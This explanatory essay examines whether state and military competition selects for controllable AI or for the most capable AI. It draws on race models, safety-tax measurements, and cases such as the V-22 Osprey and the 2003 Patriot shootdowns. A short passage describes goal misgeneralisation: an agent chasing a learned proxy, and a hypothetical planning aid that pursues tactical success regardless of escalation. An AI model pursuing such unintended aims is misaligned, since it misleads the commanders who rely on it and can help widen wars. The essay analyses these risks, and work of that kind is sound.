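# Does military and state competition favour controllable AI or the most capable AI?

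## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence, guide missiles and drones, and advise commanders. States also compete over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People who study this competition disagree about its effect on safety. Some expect it to eliminate every precaution that takes time or reduces performance. Others expect armed forces to insist on systems that obey, because a weapon they cannot direct or stop threatens them too. Both expectations concern selection pressure, meaning any process by which rivalry makes some kinds of AI spread and others disappear.

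None of this requires an arms race in the strict sense. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) pointed out that scholars usually reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, which the definition he used sets at above 10% a year. One estimate put AI research at about 0.7% of the US defence budget in fiscal year 2020. Scharre himself describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Fear is enough to start a security dilemma at any level of spending, so the argument depends little on the 0.7% figure, which is old.

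### The racing argument and the control argument

According to the racing argument, competition leads even leaders who are not reckless to neglect safety. Safety work takes money or time, or reduces performance, and whatever a developer gives up in this way is called the safety tax. A state that accepts this tax while its rival does not will fall behind, and no higher authority can make both accept it. Each state therefore skips safety work, though both might prefer a world in which both did it. Scharre compares the problem with financial markets, where regulators responded to sudden automated crashes with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no such regulator. He had already argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that the mere perception of a race could prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) extends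 the argument to governments that give up regulation for speed, and contends that each nation's sprint leaves all of them more vulnerable.

Officials sometimes openly accept imperfect alignment in exchange for speed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

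The argument that competition favours controllable AI starts with what the user wants. A commander wants a weapon that hits the target she chose, spares her own troops and stops when she calls it off. Scharre, despite his warnings, agrees that militaries want trusted systems and effective control over their own forces. He adds that military specifications often make equipment more robust than its commercial equivalent, but larger, heavier or harder to use. Armed forces therefore already choose to accept these drawbacks in exchange for robustness.

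In its strongest form, the control argument denies that making AI controllable puts a state at any disadvantage. RAND, a US research organisation, suggests that skill at managing AI risk may itself become a source of national advantage if damaging incidents grow more common. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that some alignment techniques even improve capability, much as solar power went from an expensive luxury to a cheap source of electricity. Another post there, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, argues nearly the opposite. It says that alignment methods do not help anyone train a bigger model, so they give no edge over a rival and only guard against loss of control. If that is right, the strongest form of the argument fails, but a weaker form still holds, because an army may accept some disadvantage to avoid losing control of its own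 weapons.

Both arguments can be true of the same ministry at the same time. The dispute is over which incentive prevails when the two conflict, and for which systems.

### Where the question comes from

The question has a longer history in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems aim at what people intend, than the military debate would suggest. *Desiderata for AI alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, observes that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much they sacrifice. He therefore wanted safe systems to be "competitive", meaning as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. He would accept some extra use of resources if it grew sublinearly, so that the share going to alignment research and to running the safeguards shrank towards zero as systems became more powerful.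 A developer that went from devoting 10 of its 100 units of resources to safety to devoting 20 of 1,000 would be moving in the right direction, while one that always had to devote a tenth would not.

His reason was explicitly about states. If a country handicapped its AI industry to proceed cautiously, a less cautious competitor might overtake it, and only international coordination could prevent that. Christiano still expected society to give up something for safety, with coordination becoming harder as the sacrifice grew. This graded version of the racing argument is much more plausible than the version in which any sacrifice at all rules a safeguard out.

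Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divided competitiveness into two kinds. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, may lack the first kind if the trials need elaborate simulated worlds. Imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with that same model's help, may have the first kind but lack the second if hard problems need flashes of insight that people consulting one another in this way cannot produce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, keeps the division but calls the first kind "implementation competitiveness".

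Performance competitiveness depends on what the buyer wants, so the military case could differ from the general one here. If an air force wants a drone that turns back when ordered, a drone that ignores the order is a worse drone, however fast it flies. This is the difference between the control argument, in which control is part of performance, and the racing argument, in which control reduces it. But controllable AI could still fail on training competitiveness, because a buyer who values control highly may still refuse to wait two years for it while a rival deploys.

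Researchers have measured one version of the tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training models to reason made them less safe. A second round of training on safety examples restored the safety but reduced accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on examples of flat refusal restored more safety than training on a data set called SafeChain, but it also reduced accuracy more. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) formally defines the tax as P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and P₁ is its score afterwards, or as zero if the score does not fall.

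*Safety Tax* concluded that the trade-off looked unavoidable, at least for the two-step training it examined. Later work tries to eliminate the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters that reasoning depends on while safety training adjusts the rest. The size of the tax therefore varies with the method, and a figure from one year is weak evidence of what the tax will be the next.

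These measurements also apply poorly to armed forces. "Safety" in them means declining malicious requests, but an army might well regard a model that declines a lawful order as disobedient.

### Capability, reliability, controllability, alignment

That mismatch comes from using "safe" for several different properties. Capability is how well a system performs a task when it is doing what its user wants. Reliability is how consistently it performs across the conditions it will meet in use. Controllability is how far the people in charge can direct, predict, limit and stop it. Alignment is how closely its aims match the ones people mean it to have.

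A system can be capable without being reliable, and reliable without being controllable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives an example of the first: a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An example of the second would be a missile that hits the chosen building every time, in any weather, but that nobody can recall after launch.

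The missile also shows that autonomy and lack of control are different. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from a person. The policy treats today's precision-guided weapons as roughly "semi-autonomous". A person chose the building the missile will hit, but she cannot change that choice after launch.

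Control without alignment is harder to picture, because the misalignment may stay hidden while the system works well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a series of obstacle courses (CNAS, 2026). The coin was always at the right-hand end, and when testers moved it, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. The military counterpart in the analysis is a system that has learned to pursue tactical success without regard for escalation. If such a system were used as a planning aid, an officer could shut it down at any moment but see no reason to until its advice had helped to widen a war. Alignment without control is also possible. For example, an air-defence program might pursue exactly the aims its crew intended but fire faster than any of them could intervene.

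The control argument is about controllability, and to a lesser degree reliability, so even if it is completely right, the question of alignment remains open.

### Where rivalry does its selecting

Rivalry can favour one kind of AI over another through at least four channels.

Competition selects between technologies most drastically through defeat, when states that adopt the wrong technology lose wars, territory or independence to states that adopt the right one. Scharre's example is industrialisation. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Defeat is slow and rare, but it depends on all of a technology's effects on military performance, so shooting down its own aircraft counts against an army just as reacting too late does.

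Armed forces can imitate each other without a war. They do not want to field inferior equipment, as CNAS (2021) notes, so they pursue what others appear to have. But they can copy only what they can see. A demonstration shows a weapon's speed and range, but rivals see nothing when a safeguard keeps it from firing at the wrong moment. Imitation therefore probably favours capability.

Anticipation means responding to a weapon that a rival might build. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany to develop and use its own. In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if competitors went "to Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". This is the racing argument in its strongest form, because states can be forced to respond to a system that has never been tested in battle. *Safety Co-Option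 and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and some safety organisations of feeding this fear with talk of an arms race, and says such talk lowers the safety thresholds for military AI.

The last channel is choice by buyers, and the control argument relies most on this one. Defence ministries write requirements and can reject systems that do not meet them, but they may not put control first. Scharre told TIME that the national-security establishment tends to prioritise staying ahead of competitors, and that his worry about accidents is a minority view there.

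Selection can also act when a system is developed, bought, deployed or used in battle, and pressure at one stage need not mean pressure at the next. The US military put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, yet the programme took 25 years from conception to operational deployment. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The Osprey's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste can lead a programme to skip tests, but not that a foreign rival caused the haste.

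In battle, a commander can suspend a safeguard that every earlier stage preserved. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, describes a carrier group whose commander lifts the restraints on automated point defences in a crisis, accepting a higher risk of friendly fire, and restores the restraints when tension falls. Whether the safeguard survived depends on whether we look at the purchase or the crisis.

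The answer also depends on the kind of system. Losing control of a weapon can kill the owner's troops within minutes, so armed forces have a strong reason to care about control. Decision aids find and process targets or present options to commanders. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, that militaries are automating these tasks step by step. Officers can lose control of these systems even when they can still switch them off, if they defer to faulty advice. Frontier models come mostly from private firms, and CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that commercial incentives will affect whether such systems behave reliably and controllably. A defence ministry is one customer among many for these models, so an answer that holds for missiles may not hold for them.

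### What each argument predicts

Safety features differ in what they cost and in whom they protect. The racing argument sorts them by cost. The control argument sorts them by whether they keep the owner in charge. When a rival presses, the predictions are these:

| Safety feature | Racing argument | Control argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, keeps the owner in control | Survives | Survives |
| Costly, keeps the owner in control | Goes early | Goes last, if at all |
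| Cheap, protects outsiders | Survives, since dropping it gains little | Could go either way |
| Costly, protects outsiders | Goes early | Goes early |

The second row provides the best test of the two arguments. A rule that a person must approve each shot, known as keeping a human in the loop, slows the response in a fast engagement but keeps authority with the commander. The racing argument is weakened if states keep such features under real pressure, and the control argument is weakened if they abandon them while a rival is merely gaining. Keeping a lock that barely affects a weapon's performance supports neither argument.

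The arguments also differ over who bears the burden. In the control argument, the state itself accepts higher spending, heavier equipment or slower reactions because it benefits from having controllable AI. In the racing argument, the state avoids those burdens and leaves the risk with its own soldiers, civilians and other countries. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, gives a reason to expect the second pattern even among careful states, because pathogens, computer viruses and AI systems that one country releases by accident can become a problem for every country. Deterrence does not help prevent these accidents because it only discourages deliberate attacks.

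Armed forces tolerate some kinds of accidents more than others, which makes the test harder to interpret. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside war, nearly 32% of all deaths in the force, and Scharre describes this as business as usual. But the US submarine service accepts rigorous procedures and has an extremely low accident rate. An army's tolerance for crashes is therefore weak evidence of whether it would tolerate weapons that do not follow commands.

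Slow adoption is not in itself evidence of caution, as the F-35 shows. Official statements in favour of human control or speed are weak evidence because they are easy to make. Spending on testing, or a ministry's decision to delay a deployment, is stronger evidence. The state must also be under real competitive pressure, and the degree of pressure matters. A safeguard kept through twenty quiet years has been tested much less than one kept through a month of losing a war. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how the risks a state will accept depend on its position in the race and on how sharply safety trades off against performance.

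## Why might rivalry lead states to deploy less safe AI?

According to the racing argument, leaders who all prefer a safe outcome can still produce a dangerous one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and later researchers adapted it to states competing for a military technology.

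### A race in which safety costs points

In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

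"Safety" in the model covers anything that lowers the chance of disaster, from extra testing to an off switch, so the model cannot show whether states would give up testing before they gave up control.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one of them leads by d. To overtake, the laggard has to cut its safety more than d below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can win with a safety of just under s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

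s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can keep without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and d/e. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | None | 0.8 |

The laggard never wins in these cases, and the leader takes the risk only to keep the laggard from overtaking it. At e = 0.5, complete safety by both teams would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. But against a completely safe leader, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. It would therefore break a promise of mutual caution unless somebody enforced it.

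Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk as it stands before anyone knows which team will lead. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling µ. As µ rises, capability matters more in deciding the race and a team gains less by cutting safety, so the risk falls.

Unexpectedly, the risk can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a ceiling of 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting safety would help it. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are also weak. When all capabilities are public, strong teams also cut safety if a rival is close behind.

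Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. With enmity and the ceiling both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Extra teams usually increase the risk. In the first example, it rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. The exception is a race with private capabilities and a high ceiling, where extra teams make a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

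### Luck, and the size of the prize

In this model the highest score wins for certain, which is a strong assumption to make about weapons research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a lottery weighted by performance. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

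The parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results converge on those of the 2013 model.

When decisiveness (m) is close to zero, states take no risks, because giving up safety barely improves their odds of winning. In simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge was safer, because states that saw they were far behind competed less and close rivals had less to gain from cutting corners.

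Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of a race that became more decisive is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it increased spending enormously. It carried out the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. This sequence fits the model, but fear of a German bomb cannot explain all the risks the project took. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the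 war.

Enmity in these models measures how much a state expects to lose if its rival wins, so it depends on the prize as well as on hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because a state would lose so little by coming second. Much military AI is probably similar. A better target-recognition program gives its owner an edge only until the other side has one too, and the e = 0.2 row of the table, where the race does no harm, may describe it better than the row with an 80% risk. The high-enmity cases fit a technology that decides everything at once, as some people expect superintelligence to do. They might also fit an army that is losing a war and would benefit greatly from even a modest edge.

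### When a close race is the safer one

In the 2013 model with public information, a smaller lead can only make the race more dangerous, but that changes if states can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states, each with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. In this model, a state races by deploying the technology before it knows how to do so safely.

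The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on how well its cruder technology works. Multiply the two together, and the product gives three cases:

- If it is very low, nobody deploys until the technology is safe.
- If it is moderate, the laggard waits. The danger rises if it catches up, because both states then deploy.
- If it is high, the laggard gambles on its crude version. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

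A close race is safer when the rivals are bitter and the laggard is competent but frustrated. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cutting a corner. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level has a fair chance of winning without cheating.

These results hold only for certain ranges of the other parameters. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues choose the one with the lowest risk, so they describe the most restraint that states could achieve. They warn against concluding that third countries should help a laggard catch up. They prefer efforts to reduce enmity, because enmity never increases safety in their model.

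*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because states become willing to use versions they would otherwise have left alone. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries a 16% risk of disaster. If the risk is 21%, neither deploys while one is behind, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. With the paper's other parameters, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 17% in the first case and under 4% in the second. This risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Past a certain point, further safety improvements do reduce the total risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed anyway.

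One of the draft's examples is autonomous weapons. Major powers had held back from fully autonomous weapons because they feared the weapons would mistakenly kill civilians or escalate a crisis, but partial progress on safety could persuade governments that the weapons were good enough. A state might therefore insist on better control and, once it had that control, deploy far more of the technology.

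A deal between rivals could also ease the pressure to deploy less safe AI. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

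### Racing against an imagined rival

States in the public-information models know exactly how far apart they are, but real governments have to guess. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with 40 of its own. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this build-up as the behaviour of a state that believed it was behind. However, their evidence is about the number of missiles, and they do not identify safety measures that the United States dropped because of the estimate.

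Scharre similarly argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that even without an arms race in the strict sense, belief in one could lead armed forces to cut short the testing of new AI systems. He distinguishes this from a race in speed on the battlefield, in which each side automates more decisions to keep up with the other. A country could avoid the battlefield race by keeping people in charge of its weapons, but still buy those weapons before anyone had tested them properly.

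States can take shortcuts on safety without realising how much risk they are running. The accident rate of an unfinished technology is unknown, and Scharre points out that organisations under pressure can distort their own view of the risk. Some accounts give this as a cause of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Pentagon could easily have made the same mistake with AI, since a 2019 RAND assessment found that its testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Scharre adds that senior defence leaders had at times described safety and ethics as a burden that their adversaries did not carry. Both observations date from 2021 or earlier, before the department had finished setting up the testing framework it announced that year.

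CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues that this pressure has historically been highest immediately before and during wars. Nazi Germany, for example, diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. The paper predicts that armed forces will generally manage the risks of new technology reasonably well, because they want equipment that works, but argues that they "arguably" put safety second when they fear falling behind. If that is right, their safety record in peacetime is weak evidence of how they will behave in a crisis.

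Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, written for CNAS, comes to the bleaker conclusion that a larger technological lead brings a larger risk of losing control, even if the leader doesn't cut corners. He expects complex, opaque and novel systems to produce accidents, sabotage and unforeseen effects when they interact. Other countries soon acquire whatever the leader invents, and he expects many of them to have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. He writes that the usual remedy, keeping people in the loop, is of "little and declining benefit". He would rather the Pentagon designed systems to fail gracefully, planned for accidents, and helped its opponents control their own technology.

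Danzig's argument is about many interacting systems, whereas the race models consider one disaster at a time, so better incentives would not remove the danger he describes. The executive summary does not estimate the size of that danger and says that no reliable estimate is possible. Danzig has not concluded that armed forces should slow down. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed". Someone can expect accidents and still want more speed, which is roughly the position the racing argument attributes to governments.

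### Does safety always subtract from performance?

In the score c − s, each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Armstrong and colleagues assume this rate without testing it, and their result depends heavily on it. If each unit of safety instead lowers performance by a smaller amount, a, the score becomes c − a·s, and the same derivation gives the leader a safety of d/(a·e), again with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, reducing a from 1 to a quarter raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 20%. If a is a fifth, the risk falls to zero, even though the enmity is unchanged.

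The racing argument is therefore strong when a safeguard puts a state at a large disadvantage and weak when the disadvantage is small. If a safeguard improves military performance, for instance by keeping a missile away from friendly aircraft, *a* has the opposite sign and rivalry favours the safeguard.

In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, research makes a technology both more powerful and safer to use at any given level of power, so safety and performance improve together over time. But a state still has to choose whether to deploy now or wait. Waiting takes months or years, and how much the delay harms the state depends on what its rival does meanwhile. Waiting for a safeguard can therefore put a state at a disadvantage, even if the safeguard has no drawbacks once engineers have perfected it.

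Some measures also reduce performance because they keep control at the top. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case a breakdown in communications kept them from reaching him. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war by mistake. Since he kept the decision secret, it could not have deterred anyone, and Stafford and colleagues infer that he made it to improve the chances of winning. He gave up some control over his most destructive weapons, in peacetime, so that they would work when he needed them. However, he gave that control to officers, whom he could presumably trust to understand his intentions better than a machine would.

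### Who pays for an accident?

In the 2013 model, a disaster harms every team equally, so one team's caution also protects its rivals. Actual accidents harm some people more than others. The anthrax that escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk harmed Soviet citizens. Criminals stole cyberweapons from the US government and used them against people around the world.

Rivalry may lead states to take risks even when the harm would stay at home. Stafford and colleagues' main results hold when a disaster in their model hurts only the state that caused it, because the prize for winning remains. One motive for haste does disappear, since a state no longer gains safety by deploying before a reckless rival can. They also cite Danzig's figure that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, while the US military continued its rapid change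 from biplanes to jets.

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped a different assumption, that only the winner's system can cause harm. Real programmes run many tests, and a loser's test can also go wrong. When the losers' choices affect the total risk, each state has less influence over its own safety and invests less in it, so the race becomes more dangerous. They compare this to air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. They argue that this is because a country keeps more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur. With many armies and companies testing AI at once, military AI may resemble nitrogen oxide where an accident can spread, as with an escaped cyberweapon, and sulphur where the harm stays local, as when a drone crashes on its own base.

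Leaders may also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies, because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when it faces an autocracy than when it faces another democracy. This result follows from the assumption and is not evidence about how any particular government treats AI.

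### How strongly does war select among states?

Defeat puts the strongest selection pressure on states when it destroys them, which happened far more often in the nineteenth century than it does now. Fazal's *State Death* notes that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone. But violent takeovers have been rare since 1945, which she attributes to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld. Griffiths's *The State of Secession in International Politics* gives a broader explanation, that changes in military technology, economics and ideas together reduced the pressure to seize territory.

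Even when states did die, the cause could be their location rather than backward technology. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. A buffer state might have had excellent weapons and still disappeared, so conquest is a poor way to select for better technology.

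Fazal warned that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed, and *The Return of Conquest?* describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the most threatening test of the norm against conquest since the Second World War. A state can also survive but lose territory, allies or its government, and fear of such losses is reason enough for leaders to race. The race models do not require conquest either. In them, enmity is a state's estimate of what it would lose if a rival won, and that estimate affects its behaviour whether or not the loss ever comes.

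The pressure from rivalry depends heavily on governments' judgement, because those that rarely face defeat choose their military AI mainly by copying others and guessing what rivals will do. These guesses can be wrong for years, as US estimates of Soviet missiles were in the 1950s. A ministry that overrates speed or control may not correct its mistake until it has to fight.

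## Why do armed forces want weapons they can control?

Governments have practical reasons to want control over their own weapons, whatever they guess about their rivals. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes control as the ability to predict what a system will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does something its operator did not intend. By this standard, a weapon can be out of control even when its software runs exactly as written.

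### Somebody answers for every shot

An officer who will have to answer for a shot has reason to want to make the decision herself. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They wounded two Rangers. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from this experience that armies should not let machines decide to kill in close ground combat. The story is better evidence about responsibility than about accuracy. It could support either side on accuracy, because a well-informed human made the mistake and Ramos concedes that AI might have spotted contradictions in the reports.

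Scharre notes that a commander remains responsible for an autonomous weapon even though she did not choose its targets. He contrasts this with an American bomber crew over Serbia in April 1999 that was steering a missile towards where a radar was thought to be. About 12 seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

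Officers may also have to take the blame for software that other people designed. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Investigators partly blamed the design of the ship's touch-screen steering. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) reports that the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the software's developers accountable. Anyone who expects to be blamed for a machine's failures has a personal reason to want the power to overrule it.

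Political leaders want obedient systems too. President Trump's June 2026 memo calls for the military to adopt AI faster, but wants that AI to "respect the chain of command", according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that senior US officers strongly favour keeping humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it. This is one well-placed observer's impression of what officers say in peacetime, and he expects battlefield results to decide the matter eventually.

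### Plans need predictable units

A commander who orders a battery to cover a valley plans everything else on the assumption that it will. Scharre says a weapon that has stopped responding to commands is like a mad guard dog. Friendly forces have to keep away from it even if it never attacks the wrong target.

Software behaviour becomes harder to predict as the software becomes more complex. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the problem. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can, in some cases, reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

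Neural networks, which learn from examples, add a further difficulty because even their designers often cannot explain their output. In 2015 experiments by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, image classifiers identified patterns that looked like static as animals or other objects, with over 99.6% confidence. Those results are a poor guide to how often current systems err. But Scharre's concern was that people could not predict where the errors would occur, and a lower error rate does not by itself solve that problem.

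Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that better AI will make people more important in war. According to a Georgia Tech summary, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. For example, prediction might mean estimating the chance that a vehicle is a tank, and judgement deciding whether destroying the tank is worth the danger to a school beside it. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the value of good data and clear judgement, and both may be scarce in war.

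Armed forces that value human judgement can still exercise it too early. A government that deploys an autonomous system has to decide in advance how it will respond to a crisis. CNAS warns that this limits the government's options, because nobody can anticipate every situation the system will encounter.

### One fault, many victims

Two existing anti-radar weapons show how control limits the harm from a fault. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a flying munition, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours and attack a radar that it finds on its own. If a fault made both weapons misidentify friendly radars as enemy ones, the HARM could hit a friendly radar only if one lay near the intended target, within the missile's narrow field of view. The Harpy would be much more likely to find one, and operators might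 not be able to recall Harpies already in the air. A reusable autonomous drone could do still more damage, because it could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre calls this damage potential, the harm that a failing system can do before somebody stops it. He adds that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misread a situation in exactly the same way, because people make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one program could. He therefore warns of mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side at once. Even a weapon that wrongly attacked friendly forces only once in 10,000 encounters would do so hundreds of times in a campaign involving millions of encounters.

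CNA, a US research organisation, takes a more relaxed view in *AI and Autonomy in War*. It considers the risk of fratricide and civilian casualties from commonly feared military AI scenarios to be low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process. A runaway drone is indeed dangerous only if an army sends it out with nobody able to intervene. But the larger process is itself a form of control, so CNA's conclusion depends on armies keeping that process and on the process working.

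### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March by Ding's account and 24 March by Scharre's. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. The system that identifies friendly aircraft to friendly radars should have revealed the mistake, but it failed. The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each shot. According to the British inquiry, which Ding quotes, the crew had about one minute to decide. The operator accepted the classification and authorised the launch, and both members of the Tornado's crew died.

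On 25 March another Patriot's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody died.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. That precaution failed on 2 April, when a Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The cause was probably interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false "ghost tracks". Not knowing that the track was false, an operator switched the battery from standby to ready. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, which the operator had forgotten or never known, so switching it to ready made it fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. When Scharre wrote in 2016, Army investigators still could not explain why it had hit that aircraft,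 which may simply have been nearby when the interceptor began searching for a target.

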